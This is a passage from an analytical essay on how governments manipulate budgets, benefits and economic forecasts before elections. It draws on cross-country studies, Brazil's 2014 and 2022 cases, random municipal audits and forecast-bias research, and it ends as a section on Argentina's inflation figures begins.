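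### Manipulation that the deficit does not show

A government can also court voters without raising total spending, by moving money to things they are more likely to notice. Afonso and colleagues summarise work by Katsimi and Sarantides, who found that governments in 19 rich countries shifted money from public investment to current spending around elections between 1972 and 1999. Han also found that the share of the budget going to social protection rose before elections across 63 non-democratic countries.

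No single budget line reveals electoral manipulation in every country. Some researchers expect wages and subsidies to rise because voters feel them at once, while others expect spending on roads and buildings to rise because a government can direct it to the districts whose votes it needs. An investigator therefore has to compare each line with its own history, but a budget has hundreds of lines, and some will jump in an election year by chance.

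Delay is even harder to spot. Fuest and colleagues studied 22 countries from 1960 to 2014 and found that governments often put off tax increases until after an election. The election-year budget then contains nothing unusual, and the evidence is a tax rise that comes a few months later than it should have.

A shrinking deficit does not rule out election-year budget manipulation. Bohn and Sturm (2020), in *Do expected downturns kill political budget cycles?*, studied 74 democracies from 2000 to 2016. They found that the usual election-year rise in the deficit virtually disappeared in years when forecast growth was more than one standard deviation below the average of the previous five years.

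They do not think politicians had become more honest. In their model, voters judge a government's competence by whether it provides more than they expected. If voters expect cuts because a downturn is coming, a government can impress them by cutting a little less than they feared. The manipulation is in the gap between what the government did and what voters expected, and the public accounts record only what the government did.

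### Two readings of the same literature

By the mid-2010s, researchers had enough studies of budget cycles to pool them in meta-analyses, which treat each published estimate as a data point. Two of these meta-analyses reached quite different conclusions.

Philips (2016) gathered 1,198 estimates from 88 studies and found a small but real effect of elections on budgets. To compare studies that measured different things, Philips converted each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely elections and budgets move together when the other variables stay fixed. The average was about 0.05 for spending and −0.11 for the budget balance. Squaring the second figure gives about 0.01, so elections account for roughly 1% of the variation in budget balances that the other variables leave unexplained.

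In *Political Budget Cycles*, Mandon and Cazals (2019) analyzed 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found "little, if any" systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results that support this claim.

The usual test for selective reporting is another regression:

$$r = b_0 + b_1 \, SE$$

where $r$ is the partial correlation from one estimate and $SE$ is its standard error, a measure of how imprecise it is. If researchers publish everything, imprecise estimates scatter evenly on both sides of the truth, and $b_1$ is zero. But suppose they publish only statistically significant results. An imprecise estimate has to be large to count as significant, so the least precise estimates in print will also be the largest, and $b_1$ will be positive. The intercept $b_0$ then estimates what a perfectly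 precise study would find.

The two analyses disagree partly because they included different studies. Philips included work on single countries and on local elections, where cycles tend to be stronger, but only from peer-reviewed journals. Cazals and Mandon explain in *Political Budget Cycles* (2015), an earlier version of the other analysis, that they accepted unpublished papers, where disappointing results are more likely to appear, and required each estimate to cover at least two countries. Both analyses found selective reporting. Philips judged that the effect remained despite it, mainly by checking whether results varied with the standing of the journal, which is a less direct correction than the regression above.

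The sceptical verdict is also less firm than it seems. Cazals and Mandon concluded in 2015, from 1,331 usable estimates in 58 studies, that leaders do manipulate budgets, though moderately, and that the literature exaggerates how much. The published version four years later used fewer studies and found "little, if any" manipulation. Since the same two researchers reached both conclusions, the true average is probably small enough that reasonable choices about method determine whether it is detected. De Haan and colleagues cite both meta-analyses and read them as agreeing that the cycle is real but economically small.

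A small average effect is of little help in investigating a single government. Afonso and colleagues estimate that when growth slows by one percentage point, primary spending as a share of GDP rises by about 0.24 percentage points, mainly because GDP is smaller. A two-point slowdown moves the ratio about as much as an election does, so an investigator could not tell from total spending alone whether a half-point rise in any one election year was due to the election or to slower growth. The cross-country result gives investigators a reason to look and a rough idea of when to start, but evidence against a particular government must come from elsewhere, such as the timing of individual measures or the documents behind them.

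Investigators also risk the kind of selective reporting that Mandon and Cazals found. If they search a suspect government's accounts in many ways and publish only the search that found something, they will exaggerate the evidence in the same way.

### Whether the spending wins votes

The theory assumes that voters reward a pre-election boom, and Cazals and Mandon list evidence for and against this. Sam Peltzman found in 1992 that American voters punish incumbents who spend more. Brender's 2003 study found much the same in Israel, as did Drazen and Marcela Eslava's 2010 study of Colombian mayors. But Sakurai and Menezes-Filho found that higher spending helped Brazilian mayors, and Jones and colleagues found the same for Argentine governors.

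Arvate and colleagues suggested in 2009 that budget manipulation helps incumbents where voters are less informed. That fits the American and Israeli results, but it doesn't obviously explain why spending would hurt mayors in Colombia and help them in Brazil. Voters may also like new roads but dislike the borrowing. An incumbent would then do best by moving money towards pivotal voters while keeping the deficit steady, which studies of the deficit would miss.

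These studies also have trouble separating cause from effect. A government that expects to lose has the strongest reason to spend. If it spends heavily and then loses, spending will appear to lose votes, even if the government would have lost by more without it.

The threat of voters punishing deficits could deter incumbents if they believed it, and there is some evidence that they do when debt is already high. In the EU, Afonso and colleagues found that spending rose before elections by 0.58% of GDP in countries with debt below 90% of GDP, but by only about 0.1% in countries with more debt. They suggest that public worry about debt changes what politicians think will be popular. However, worried lenders could have the same effect by making it expensive to borrow for pre-election spending. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two groups of countries is also fairly weak.

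### Rules, transparency and scrutiny

A fiscal rule is a standing limit on deficits, debt or spending. Some countries, such as Brazil, also restrict particular benefits in election years. De Haan and colleagues scored each country's rules on an index of up to about 4. Rules scored higher if they had a firmer legal basis, covered more of the government and came with formal enforcement. Elections affected budgets only where the score was below about 1.5. Gootjes and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

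This is encouraging, but as with central bank independence, the countries that adopt strict rules may be the ones that already dislike deficits. Under strong rules, elections could also still have an effect that the estimates are too imprecise to detect.

EU enlargement offers a better comparison, because researchers can study the same countries before and after they came under EU budget rules. Afonso and colleagues estimate that spending rose before elections by about 1.5% of GDP in countries that had not yet joined and by about 0.4% in members. However, most of the countries that joined after 2000 were young post-communist democracies. Their voters were gaining experience of elections over the same years, so Brender and Drazen's explanation would also predict a shrinking pre-election increase.

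Rules can also push manipulation somewhere else. Villavicencio and Oriola studied EU members from 1995 to 2022 and found that strong rules dampened pre-election spending but may have encouraged governments to cut taxes instead. Hyde and O'Mahony found a stranger substitution in 94 developing countries between 1990 and 2004. Governments were most likely to manipulate their budgets when foreign observers were monitoring the election, apparently because observers made it harder to cheat at the polls. A safeguard that watches one thing can make the unwatched alternatives more attractive. (Optimistic official forecasts are one of these, since they can make a budget appear to satisfy a rule that it will later break.)

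Hyde and O'Mahony also found less manipulation in countries under an IMF programme, in which the International Monetary Fund lends on conditions and reviews the government's finances. De Haan and colleagues found that the election-year rises in spending and in the wage bill were no longer significant under such programmes, though the deficit still widened slightly. Few governments would accept such supervision unless they needed the money, so it has limited use as a general remedy.

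Transparency and a free press are supposed to work differently, by telling voters what is happening in time for them to react. Rogoff and Sibert's model leaves out this kind of monitoring. In 2006, James Alt and David Lassen linked larger cycles in rich countries to less transparent budgets, and Veiga and colleagues found in 2017 that media freedom weakens cycles. De Haan and colleagues measured how informed voters were by multiplying secondary schooling by press freedom, reasoning that people need both the news and the education to interpret it. Where this measure was high, elections had no significant effect on the deficit.

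The evidence on checks and balances is weaker. Bohn and Sturm cite several studies that found cycles where checks on the executive were limited or access to free media was poor. But de Haan and colleagues tested a range of conditions that might change the size of the cycle and found no clear effect for most of them, including checks and balances. Coalition partners may also act as a check, since a giveaway that helps one party can hurt another. In the EU, spending rose before elections by about 0.4% of GDP under coalitions and 0.9% under single-party governments, though this difference is also statistically uncertain.

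Political freedom, good schools, transparent budgets and strong rules tend to occur in the same countries. Cross-country data can show that manipulation is less common there, but can't easily show which safeguard is responsible.

### Dating fiscal measures with a language model

Most of this research infers governments' decisions from budget totals. Researchers can instead read each measure a government announced and record the date of the announcement. Economists have done this by hand for decades, but the work is slow and covers few countries.

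Das, Furceri and colleagues (2026), in the IMF working paper *AI Meets Fiscal Policy*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to analyze quarterly reports on 64 countries from 1952 to 2023 by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. They used a fixed prompt to instruct it to identify government spending measures and the reasons stated for them, and to exclude any that responded to current economic conditions, such as a recession. The model then coded each quarter's remaining measures as an expansion (+1), a cut (−1) or nothing clear (0). It coded Ghana as +1 in the third quarter of 2010, for example, because the country's parliament approved a $10 billion housing deal. Slightly more than half of the 16,029 country-quarters contained an expansion or a cut.

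Das and colleagues wanted to estimate how much output rises when governments spend more, not to find budget cycles, but their checks on the model are relevant to using it for detection. They compared the model's coding of 200 reports with earlier coding by Christina and David Romer. The two matched on the direction of policy in 32 of 35 cases and on the motive in 76 of 79. When they ran the same prompt 51 times on 20 reports, the direction never changed, but the model's ratings of the measures' size did.

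In one of its few real errors, the model missed a remark in a report on South Korea that the government had acted "with an eye to elections". One miss is little evidence of the model's general accuracy. The larger problem is that the prompt for the main database forbids the model to infer motives that the report does not state. A government that raises pensions to win votes will normally cite fairness as its reason, and the database will record fairness as the motive unless the report gives a different one.

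Even so, dated measures can help an investigator in a way that totals cannot, because each measure is a decision that somebody took in a particular quarter, whereas a deficit can grow because the economy slowed. Das and colleagues kept the passages behind each classification, so a sceptic can check them. Bhasin and Loungani, in *Identifying Episodes of Fiscal Austerity*, used a language model in a similar way to date spending cuts and tax rises in 17 rich countries, and they too emphasise that the method leaves a documented trail of steps.

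In the database, the announced measures in the reports led to much smaller changes in actual spending over the following year or two when a national election was due in the same quarter or the next. This was true even after allowing for how much political support the government had.

This can be reconciled with the evidence that spending rises before elections if the spending voters see before polling day was decided a year or more earlier, as the early rise in EU investment suggests. Measures announced in the last few months would mostly take effect after the vote, when the government may be out of office or no longer interested in them. The database cannot confirm this explanation because it does not separate a measure's announcement from its implementation. It also records only the direction of each measure, so a small subsidy counts as much as a national pension increase.

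An obvious next step would be to count expansions and cuts by their distance from scheduled elections and compare them with the same quarters in other years. A watchdog could do this before a vote because country reports come out every quarter, while the full-year deficit for an election year is often not known until after the vote.

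## Brazil's limits on election-year benefits

A government can obey a fiscal rule and still hand out money just before a vote. Brazil's 1997 elections law also restricts what officials may do with public resources around an election, and a paragraph that Congress added in 2006 forbids them to give away goods, money or benefits in an election year. According to *Legislação eleitoral e vedações aos agentes públicos contidas no art. 73*, this ban starts on the first day of the year, months before the campaign.

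The paragraph, which a federal legal opinion on gov.br quotes, makes exceptions for public calamities, states of emergency, and social programmes that already had a legal basis and a running budget the year before. Without these exceptions, flood victims could go without help in an election year and existing welfare payments would have to stop. The electoral court has read the ban strictly in small matters, holding, for example, that agencies may not give away confiscated perishable food.

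### The 2022 emergency

In 2022 President Jair Bolsonaro was running for re-election against a former president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The main cash benefit for poor families, Auxílio Brasil, paid R$400 a month, or roughly $75. On 14 July, 80 days before the first round of voting, Congress amended the constitution to recognise a state of emergency. The grounds, according to the text in Câmara dos Deputados' *Emenda Constitucional nº 123, de 2022* (2022), were an extraordinary and unforeseeable rise in the price of oil and fuel. The amendment then set out what the government could spend:

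| Measure | Limit (R$ billion) |
|---|---|
| R$200 a month extra for Auxílio Brasil families from August to December, and places for all eligible families | 26 |
| R$1,000 a month for self-employed truck drivers | 5.4 |
| Support for states that gave ethanol producers tax credits | 3.8 |
| Free public transport for older people | 2.5 |
| Payments to taxi drivers | 2 |
| Larger cooking-gas vouchers | 1.05 |
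| A food programme, Alimenta Brasil | 0.5 |

The total comes to about R$41 billion. The emergency exempted all of it from the government's deficit target and spending cap, as well as from the election-year ban.

The exception could defeat the ban because the 1997 law does not say how serious a "state of emergency" must be. Congress also wrote its declaration of emergency into the constitution, which outranks an ordinary law. A judge applying the 1997 law would therefore find that the exception applied, and only the Supreme Court could strike down the declaration.

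Amending Brazil's constitution requires a three-fifths vote in both houses, which ought to give the opposition a chance to resist. But Brasil de Fato (2022), a left-leaning news outlet, reported that opposition members also voted for the amendment because they worried about the effects of the economic crisis. They tried to remove the emergency clause and failed. Relying on the opposition to block manipulation is least effective when the manipulation gives voters something they need.

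Critics disputed whether the emergency was real. Fuel prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, but while Congress was still considering the amendment, a formal complaint quoted by Brasil de Fato alleged that the government had manufactured the emergency to serve Bolsonaro's campaign. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, later argued that the exchange rate, inflation and the oil price had all been more favourable than a year earlier. His argument is weak on oil, because crude cost considerably more in July 2022 than in July 2021.

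The design of the payments is better evidence. Truck drivers could collect their R$1,000 without showing that they had bought any diesel, and most of the money went to families because they were poor, whatever they spent on fuel. The extra R$200 began in August, just as the campaign did. (It stopped in December, but that proves little, because emergency credits in Brazil normally lapse with the budget year.)

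The government might have defended part of the package without relying on an emergency. The law behind Auxílio Brasil is dated 29 December 2021, three days before the election-year ban began, and payments had started that November under a temporary decree. Raising payments under an existing programme arguably falls within the third exception. The payments to truck and taxi drivers were new, so they did need the emergency as a justification.

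Bolsonaro lost the runoff on 30 October by 49.1% to 50.9%, though the money may still have won him votes. Lula's lawyers accused the government of bringing benefit payments forward between the two rounds and of adding 500,000 families to Auxílio Brasil in October. Cleber Toledo's *TSE abre ações contra Bolsonaro e aliados por ataque às eleições* reports that the electoral court opened a case on these claims.

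Lula had also promised to keep the benefit at R$600. In December 2022 Congress passed another amendment to make room in the budget for it and for an extra R$150 per child up to age six (Senado Federal, 2022). Because both main candidates supported the increase, it is harder to argue that it harmed the public. Keeping the benefit after the election also fits the ratchet that de Haan and colleagues found in deficits across countries.

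### What the courts did afterwards

The Supreme Court struck down the emergency and the payments on 1 August 2024, 21 months after the runoff. Judge Flávio Dino called the amendment a way round the electoral rules, and most of the court agreed, according to Congresso em Foco's *Dois anos depois, STF declara inconstitucional emenda usada por Bolsonaro nas eleições*. André Mendonça, who was in charge of the case, wanted to dismiss it because the payments had ended in 2022. Bolsonaro had appointed him and the other dissenter, Nunes Marques.

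Nobody has to pay the money back. Asking poor families to repay it would be cruel, but without repayment the ruling has little deterrent effect. A president could see from this timetable that the money is spent before the vote and the judgment comes well after it. Only a court order suspending the payments before polling day would change that calculation, and few judges would like to cut off a popular benefit in the middle of a campaign.

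Two rulings by Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, declared Bolsonaro ineligible for office, but neither was about the R$41 billion. In June 2023 the court barred him for eight years for abusing political power and misusing the media (Itabira Online). A later judgment (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2025) concerned the bicentenary of Brazil's independence on 7 September 2022. The government held an official parade in Brasília, and Bolsonaro then held a rally from a sound truck on a nearby street, while public television covered the whole event. The court found that he had used public resources and the prerogatives of his office for his campaign.

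The October 2026 presidential election was the first since the Supreme Court's decision. That spring, the state of Paraná's legal office (Procuradoria-Geral do Estado do Paraná) issued guidance for officials, *Manual de Condutas Vedadas aos Agentes Públicos em Ano Eleitoral* (2026), with a calendar showing when each restriction starts. It covers free benefits, increases in staff spending during the last 180 days of a term, and commitments that a government lacks the cash to meet. A manual like this helps officials who want to obey the law and makes it harder for others to claim they didn't know it. It would have made no difference in 2022, because the government didn't break the law but got it changed.

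Colombia goes further than Brazil in one respect, because its 2005 Ley de Garantías restricts how public bodies spend money, instead of which benefits they provide. For four months before a presidential election, they may not award most contracts without competition, and their hiring is limited. Proving a violation doesn't require proving a motive. But Colombia's Congress suspended part of these restrictions through the 2022 budget law, and the Constitutional Court didn't overturn the suspension until May 2022, the month of the presidential vote.

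When officials know the date a freeze starts, they can sign contracts in the weeks before it, much as Brazil's government had Auxílio Brasil running before January 2022. An investigator should therefore compare the month before a freeze with the same month in other years.

### Late payments before the 2014 election

Eight years before Bolsonaro's emergency, President Dilma Rousseff's government kept paying benefits in an election year by a much less visible method, which Brazilians call *pedaladas fiscais*, or fiscal pedalling.

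Caixa Econômica Federal, a state-owned bank, paid several benefits on the government's behalf, including unemployment insurance and Bolsa Família, then the main cash benefit for poor families. The Treasury was supposed to deposit the money for these benefits in accounts at Caixa. From the second half of 2013 it was often late, and Caixa paid the benefits out of its own funds. An official of the federal audit court told a Senate hearing that the unemployment insurance account was overdrawn almost every day for a year, by more than R$3 billion at the worst point (Senado Federal, *28ª Reunião da Comissão de Assuntos Econômicos*, 2015).

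The Treasury also owed money to other state banks, which made cheap loans to firms and farmers on its promise to make up the difference in interest. By June 2014 it owed R$19.6 billion to the development bank BNDES and R$7.9 billion to Banco do Brasil, according to the audit court (TCU) slides *Atraso nos repasses do Tesouro a bancos federais*.

To see how this flattered the accounts, you need to know how Brazil measures its primary balance. The central bank does not add up revenue and spending. It looks at how much the government's net debt has changed:

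$$\text{primary balance} = -\Delta(\text{net debt})$$

with interest left out. Suppose Caixa pays out R$2 billion in benefits and the Treasury reimburses it. The Treasury has R$2 billion less, net debt is R$2 billion higher, and the primary balance is R$2 billion worse. If the Treasury doesn't reimburse Caixa, it owes the bank R$2 billion, and net debt should rise by exactly as much. But the central bank's figures left many of these debts out, so the spending vanished from the balance until the Treasury paid.

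The auditors found about R$40 billion missing from net debt. The omissions improved the primary balance by more than R$10 billion in 2013 and more than R$7 billion in 2014. In one smaller trick, the Treasury began in February 2014 to issue some payment orders for oil and mining royalties after 5:10 p.m., so that the money left its account the following month.

The case began in August 2014, when Júlio Marcelo de Oliveira, a prosecutor attached to the audit court, filed a complaint after following discussion of "creative accounting" in universities and the press. The auditors did their fieldwork between September and November, a period that included the election. They finished their report in December, and the court ruled in April 2015, almost six months after Rousseff won a second term.

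The auditors compared the banks' financial statements with the official debt figures, because even when the Treasury delayed its payments, the banks still recorded what it owed them. They also compared the dates when ministries requested money with the dates when the Treasury released it. The central bank had also noticed Caixa's growing claim on the government, and added it to the debt figures in August 2014.

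Others could have acted earlier. Valor Econômico, a business newspaper, reported that the Treasury secretary, Arno Augustin, received a warning in a 97-page internal document in November 2013, and that the finance ministry's leaders treated it as a rebellion by junior staff. At the hearing, the audit court's official confirmed to a senator that the court had demanded nothing for five years while the BNDES debt grew.

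The election does not fully explain the late payments, since the BNDES arrears started building up in December 2010, just after an election, and the Caixa overdrafts began more than a year before the 2014 vote. The timing of the government's budget forecast changes was more suspicious. By the end of August 2014 the government had achieved less than 1% of its primary surplus target (R$356 million of R$39.2 billion), yet it still reported that it did not need to hold back spending. In November, weeks after the runoff, it cut its revenue forecast by R$38 billion and raised its forecast of mandatory spending by R$22 billion. The labour ministry had been warning the budget office about higher spending since early in the year.

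### The impeachment of Dilma Rousseff

In October 2015 the audit court unanimously advised Congress to reject the government's accounts for 2014. The government protested that Augusto Nardes, the judge who led the review, had acted politically (Congresso em Foco's *Por unanimidade, TCU recomenda ao Congresso rejeição das contas de Dilma*). On 30 December the Treasury announced it had paid off R$72.4 billion in late payments, including R$55.6 billion from 2014 (Congresso em Foco's *Governo paga R$ 72 bi de pedaladas*). By then the lower house was already considering a request to impeach Rousseff, based partly on those late payments. The Senate removed her from office on 31 August 2016 by 61 votes to 20.

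The dispute is partly about whether a late payment is a loan. Brazil's Fiscal Responsibility Law forbids a government to borrow from a bank it controls, and the audit court held that the Treasury had done so. Slides setting out the government's side, published by ConJur (2023), quote the court's concession that it would be unreasonable to call very short delays loans when the contract provided for them. Caixa's contract allowed for shortfalls and let the bank stop paying benefits if the money ran out. But the account was overdrawn almost every day for a year, which is hard to describe as a very short delay.

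Rousseff's defenders also say that earlier governments did the same without punishment. The auditors responded with a chart of the benefit accounts over the previous ten years, arguing that the shortfalls of 2014 were more frequent and much larger. Their response addresses the scale of the shortfalls but not the complaint about fair warning, since the court had let the BNDES debt grow for years.

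The Senate convicted her over late payments and spending decrees from 2015, after she had been re-elected, and not over the conduct of 2014. This further weakens the link with the election. Eduardo Cunha, the speaker who let the request go ahead, was facing corruption allegations and had fallen out with her party. One can therefore believe both that the government misreported its finances before an election, which the banks' books show fairly clearly, and that Congress removed the president mainly for other reasons.

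That makes it hard to tell whether the episode will deter future presidents from hiding debts. They might conclude that doing so is dangerous, or dangerous only for a president who has lost control of Congress.

### Random audits of mayors

Brazil has much better evidence on audits from its towns, because for years it chose towns to audit by lottery. In 2003 the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), the federal government's internal control office, began drawing municipalities at public events held alongside the national lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how the mayor had spent federal money, then published their findings.

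Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the lottery to measure what this information did to mayors at the October 2004 elections. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand again. Voters in 205 of them got the audit results before polling day, and voters in the other 168 only afterwards. Since chance decided which was which, the second group shows how the mayors in the first would have done without the publicity. For each report, Ferraz and Finan counted violations involving rigged contracts, diverted funds or inflated invoices, and estimated

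$$E = \alpha + \beta_0 C + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 (A \times C) + \dots$$

where $E$ is 1 if the mayor won re-election and 0 if not, $C$ is the number of violations, and $A$ is 1 if the audit came out before the vote. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much more each violation hurts a mayor when voters learn of it in time.

Publishing an audit before the election had no detectable effect on average. The re-election rate was 3.6 percentage points lower, but this was well within the margin of error. The average combines two opposite effects, because voters already assumed that most mayors were somewhat corrupt. Early publication cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points if auditors found two violations and by almost 14 if they found three. It raised the chance by 17 points if they found no corruption and the town had a local radio station. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, a challenger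 showed the report on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes.

The lottery randomized when a town was audited, but not how corrupt its mayor was or whether it had a radio station. The radio result could therefore reflect other differences between towns with and without stations, although it remained when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, population and political competition.

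*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) examines whether audits make mayors behave better later, using the fact that the lottery sometimes picked the same town twice. By 2015 the CGU had audited 1,949 municipalities, about 14% of them more than once. Within each round from July 2006 to March 2013, Avis and colleagues compared towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. Those with a previous audit had about 8% fewer corrupt acts. Ordinary mismanagement, such as badly kept paperwork, was no different.

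The true effect of the audits is probably larger, since mayors also learn from audits in neighbouring municipalities. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that mayors had simply got better at hiding corruption.

A previous audit made legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a conviction of the mayor, about 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of how mayors weigh the risks and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal action, and a smaller share to voters. This split depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the 8%, which comes from the lottery. It is still plausible, because a conviction can keep a mayor out of politics for at least five years.

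The auditors looked for theft and fraud, so they posed little risk to a mayor who timed a legal giveaway for September. The lottery also excluded spending by the federal government, which the CGU is part of. A president could therefore delay a payment to Caixa without any risk that the lottery would select the ministry responsible.

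## Official forecasts and inflation figures checked against outside sources

Auditors could show that Brazil's 2014 accounts were wrong because the state banks had recorded what the Treasury owed them. A growth forecast has no such independent record to check it against. Honest forecasters often miss by a percentage point or more, so a finance ministry that adds a few tenths of a point before an election can pass off the change as an ordinary error.

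Cipullo and Reslow (2022), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked for those few tenths in the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden. Their starting point is that people vote before they can see the full effects of a government's policies. A good growth forecast in the news makes the government look competent. Simplified a little, the overestimate in their model is

$$b = \frac{R\,\gamma}{2\tau}\,g$$

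Here $R$ is how much the government wants to win, $\gamma$ is how far the forecast moves voters' opinion of the government, and $g$ is how likely a small shift in opinion is to decide the election. $\tau$ measures how much forecasters already know about growth. When they know more, a wrong forecast damages the government's reputation more, so the bias is smaller.

As with election-year taxes in Rogoff and Sibert's model, governments exaggerate their forecasts even when voters expect them to. But the exaggeration wins extra votes only if voters take the forecasts at face value.

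### Three comparisons at once

A finance ministry's forecast can turn out too high in an election year without manipulation. The ministry may be optimistic every year. A forecast made before a September vote also rests on less information than one made after it, and elections can make the economy harder for everyone to predict.

Cipullo and Reslow therefore combined three comparisons. They compared the government with banks and other forecasters predicting the same year's growth, forecasts from before the vote with forecasts from later in the same year, and election years with other years. Their equation is

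$$E_{ith} = \theta_i + \delta_h + \mu_y + \alpha C_t + \beta\,(G_i \times C_t) + \varepsilon_{ith}$$

where $E_{ith}$ is the forecast that institution $i$ published at time $t$, minus what growth turned out to be. $C_t$ is 1 in the months of an election year before the vote, and $G_i$ is 1 for the government. The other terms absorb each forecaster's usual optimism ($\theta_i$), how far ahead the forecast looks ($\delta_h$) and anything that made a given year hard to predict for everyone ($\mu_y$). For example, if the ministry is 0.5 points too high before elections while everyone else is 0.2 too high, and they do equally well at other times, then $\beta$ is 0.3.

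The estimates of $\beta$, in percentage points of growth, were:

| | Month of elections | Forecast for the election year | Forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.27 |
| Sweden | September | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| United Kingdom | May or June | 0.16 | 0.02 (not significant) |

Average growth in the three samples was between 1.6% and 2.5%, so the governments overstated it by up to 13%. The model also predicts which year's forecast a government would inflate. By an American election in November, most of the year's data are in and a wrong forecast for that year would be embarrassing, so the government does better to exaggerate next year's growth. Before a spring election in Britain, growth for the current year is still uncertain enough for the government to exaggerate it.

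The samples are more limited than they appear in the table. The British one covers three elections, all under Labour governments. The American forecasts come from the Livingston Survey, a twice-yearly poll of forecasters. The "government" forecasts are from respondents the survey labels as governmental, about 3% of the total, and are not the administration's official forecasts.

The bias was larger where winning mattered more. In the United States, the overestimate of next year's growth was about 0.4 points when the president could run again and close to zero when he could not. It was also about 0.4 points when the president's party controlled both houses of Congress and 0.2 when it did not, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The model predicts such a difference because a president who has to bargain with the other party gets less of the credit for growth. The evidence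 on close races is stronger. In Sweden, the overestimate was 0.54 points when January polls put the government on the edge of a stable majority, compared with 0.31 on average.

Cipullo and Reslow concede that none of this proves intent. Officials may have written an honest forecast that ministers raised before publication. Or the original forecast may have been too high, because governments grow overconfident during campaigns or because staff want to please their ministers. The published number looks the same in each case. The link with close races fits deliberate manipulation well, but staff would also try harder to please their ministers in a close race. In Sweden the bias lasted for some months after the vote and then faded. The ministry could have been quietly correcting a deliberate exaggeration, or it could have been sincerely optimistic and revised its forecasts as new data arrived.

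In Britain, and for next year's growth in Sweden, the forecast bias was concentrated in years without a cut in taxes on labour. This makes it less likely that governments were innocently overrating the effect of their own tax cuts, because that error should produce the largest bias in years when they cut taxes.

The method needs data from many elections. Errors in the American next-year forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, about seven times the estimated bias, so an investigator could not identify a tuned forecast from a single election without the ministry's internal drafts.

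### Taking the forecast away from the finance ministry

During the 2010 British election campaign, the opposition leader, David Cameron, accused the government of manipulating the Treasury's forecasts. After winning, he gave responsibility for forecasting to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and later spoke of the "fiddled forecasts and fake figures" that came before it.

Cipullo and Reslow compared the OBR's record up to 2018 with the Treasury's. The Treasury's forecasts of next year's growth had been consistently more optimistic than other forecasters', by about 0.4 percentage points, and the OBR removed most of that bias. But the extra bias before elections did not shrink. As a possible explanation, they note that politicians still appoint the OBR's leaders, who may want to please the government to keep their posts. They also cite a newspaper report that the Treasury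 had tried to meddle with the forecasts.

I would put little weight on the second result. The 95% range for the change in election-year forecasts is roughly 0.12 points lower to 0.12 points higher, and the original bias was only 0.17, so the OBR could have removed two-thirds of it without the test detecting the change. The data also cover only two elections under the OBR, in 2015 and 2017. The OBR published its spring 2017 forecast about six weeks before the prime minister called that year's election, so it can hardly have tilted the figures to influence the vote.

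The OBR has several legal protections. *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), by the UK parliament's Treasury Committee, explains that a 2011 law lets the OBR demand any government information it reasonably needs and requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. The government can't appoint or dismiss the OBR's three leaders without the committee's consent. But the committee can't approve a new leader until the Treasury nominates one. The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders got early access to an OBR report, and the Treasury took more than six months to nominate Jonathan Haskel as his successor.

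Among similar bodies abroad, only those in Belgium and the Netherlands also produce their government's official forecasts. Many others publish a rival forecast without replacing the official one. That arrangement can be tested in Sweden, where several public agencies publish forecasts alongside the finance ministry's. Cipullo and Reslow found a significant pre-election bias only in the ministry's forecasts. They found none in those of the National Institute of Economic Research, which answers to the ministry but has a duty to forecast independently. They also found none in three other agencies' forecasts of the next year's growth, where the ministry's bias was largest, but the estimate for the election year itself is too imprecise to rule out bias at those agencies.

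A Swedish voter could therefore have compared the ministry's forecast with an honest public one before polling day. A government can keep control of its own forecast under this arrangement, as long as it tolerates a competing one. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) also has a section comparing its forecasts with outside forecasts.

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. It compared countries that had just set up an independent fiscal institution, often called a fiscal council, with those that had not yet done so. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a council being set up, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four or five. The slow improvement suggests that governments change their habits as scrutiny continues. *Independent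 fiscal councils* (2019) had described its own evidence for this as tentative.

The British case shows that more accurate forecasts can still have an electoral bias. But councils also seem to help where governments have a different reason to exaggerate. According to *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, euro-area governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were above the EU's limit of 3% of GDP, and kept forecasting a rapid improvement that did not come. The bias was smaller in countries with an independent fiscal institution.

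### When the outsiders are biased too

An outside forecast is a useful check only if it is made independently of the government's. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, examined deficit forecasts for 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007 and found that those of international agencies had some of the same faults as the governments' own. Finance ministries have information that the agencies' staff lack. When staff adjust their forecasts towards a ministry's to make use of that information, they can also pick up its political bias.

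Private forecasters can also be politically biased. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes research by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert, who matched forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey with their party affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters. This gap is at least as large as the government bias that Cipullo and Reslow were looking for.

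Partisan bias among forecasters does not undermine their result, because bias that is constant all year does not affect a comparison of the months before and after a vote. They also found that private forecasters did not change their behaviour during campaigns. But such bias could mislead anyone who compares a single official forecast with a single private one. An average of many forecasters is safer, provided they don't all lean the same way.

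### Argentina's consumer price index

Argentina's inflation figures raise a different problem, because outsiders caught the manipulation almost at once and it went on for years anyway.

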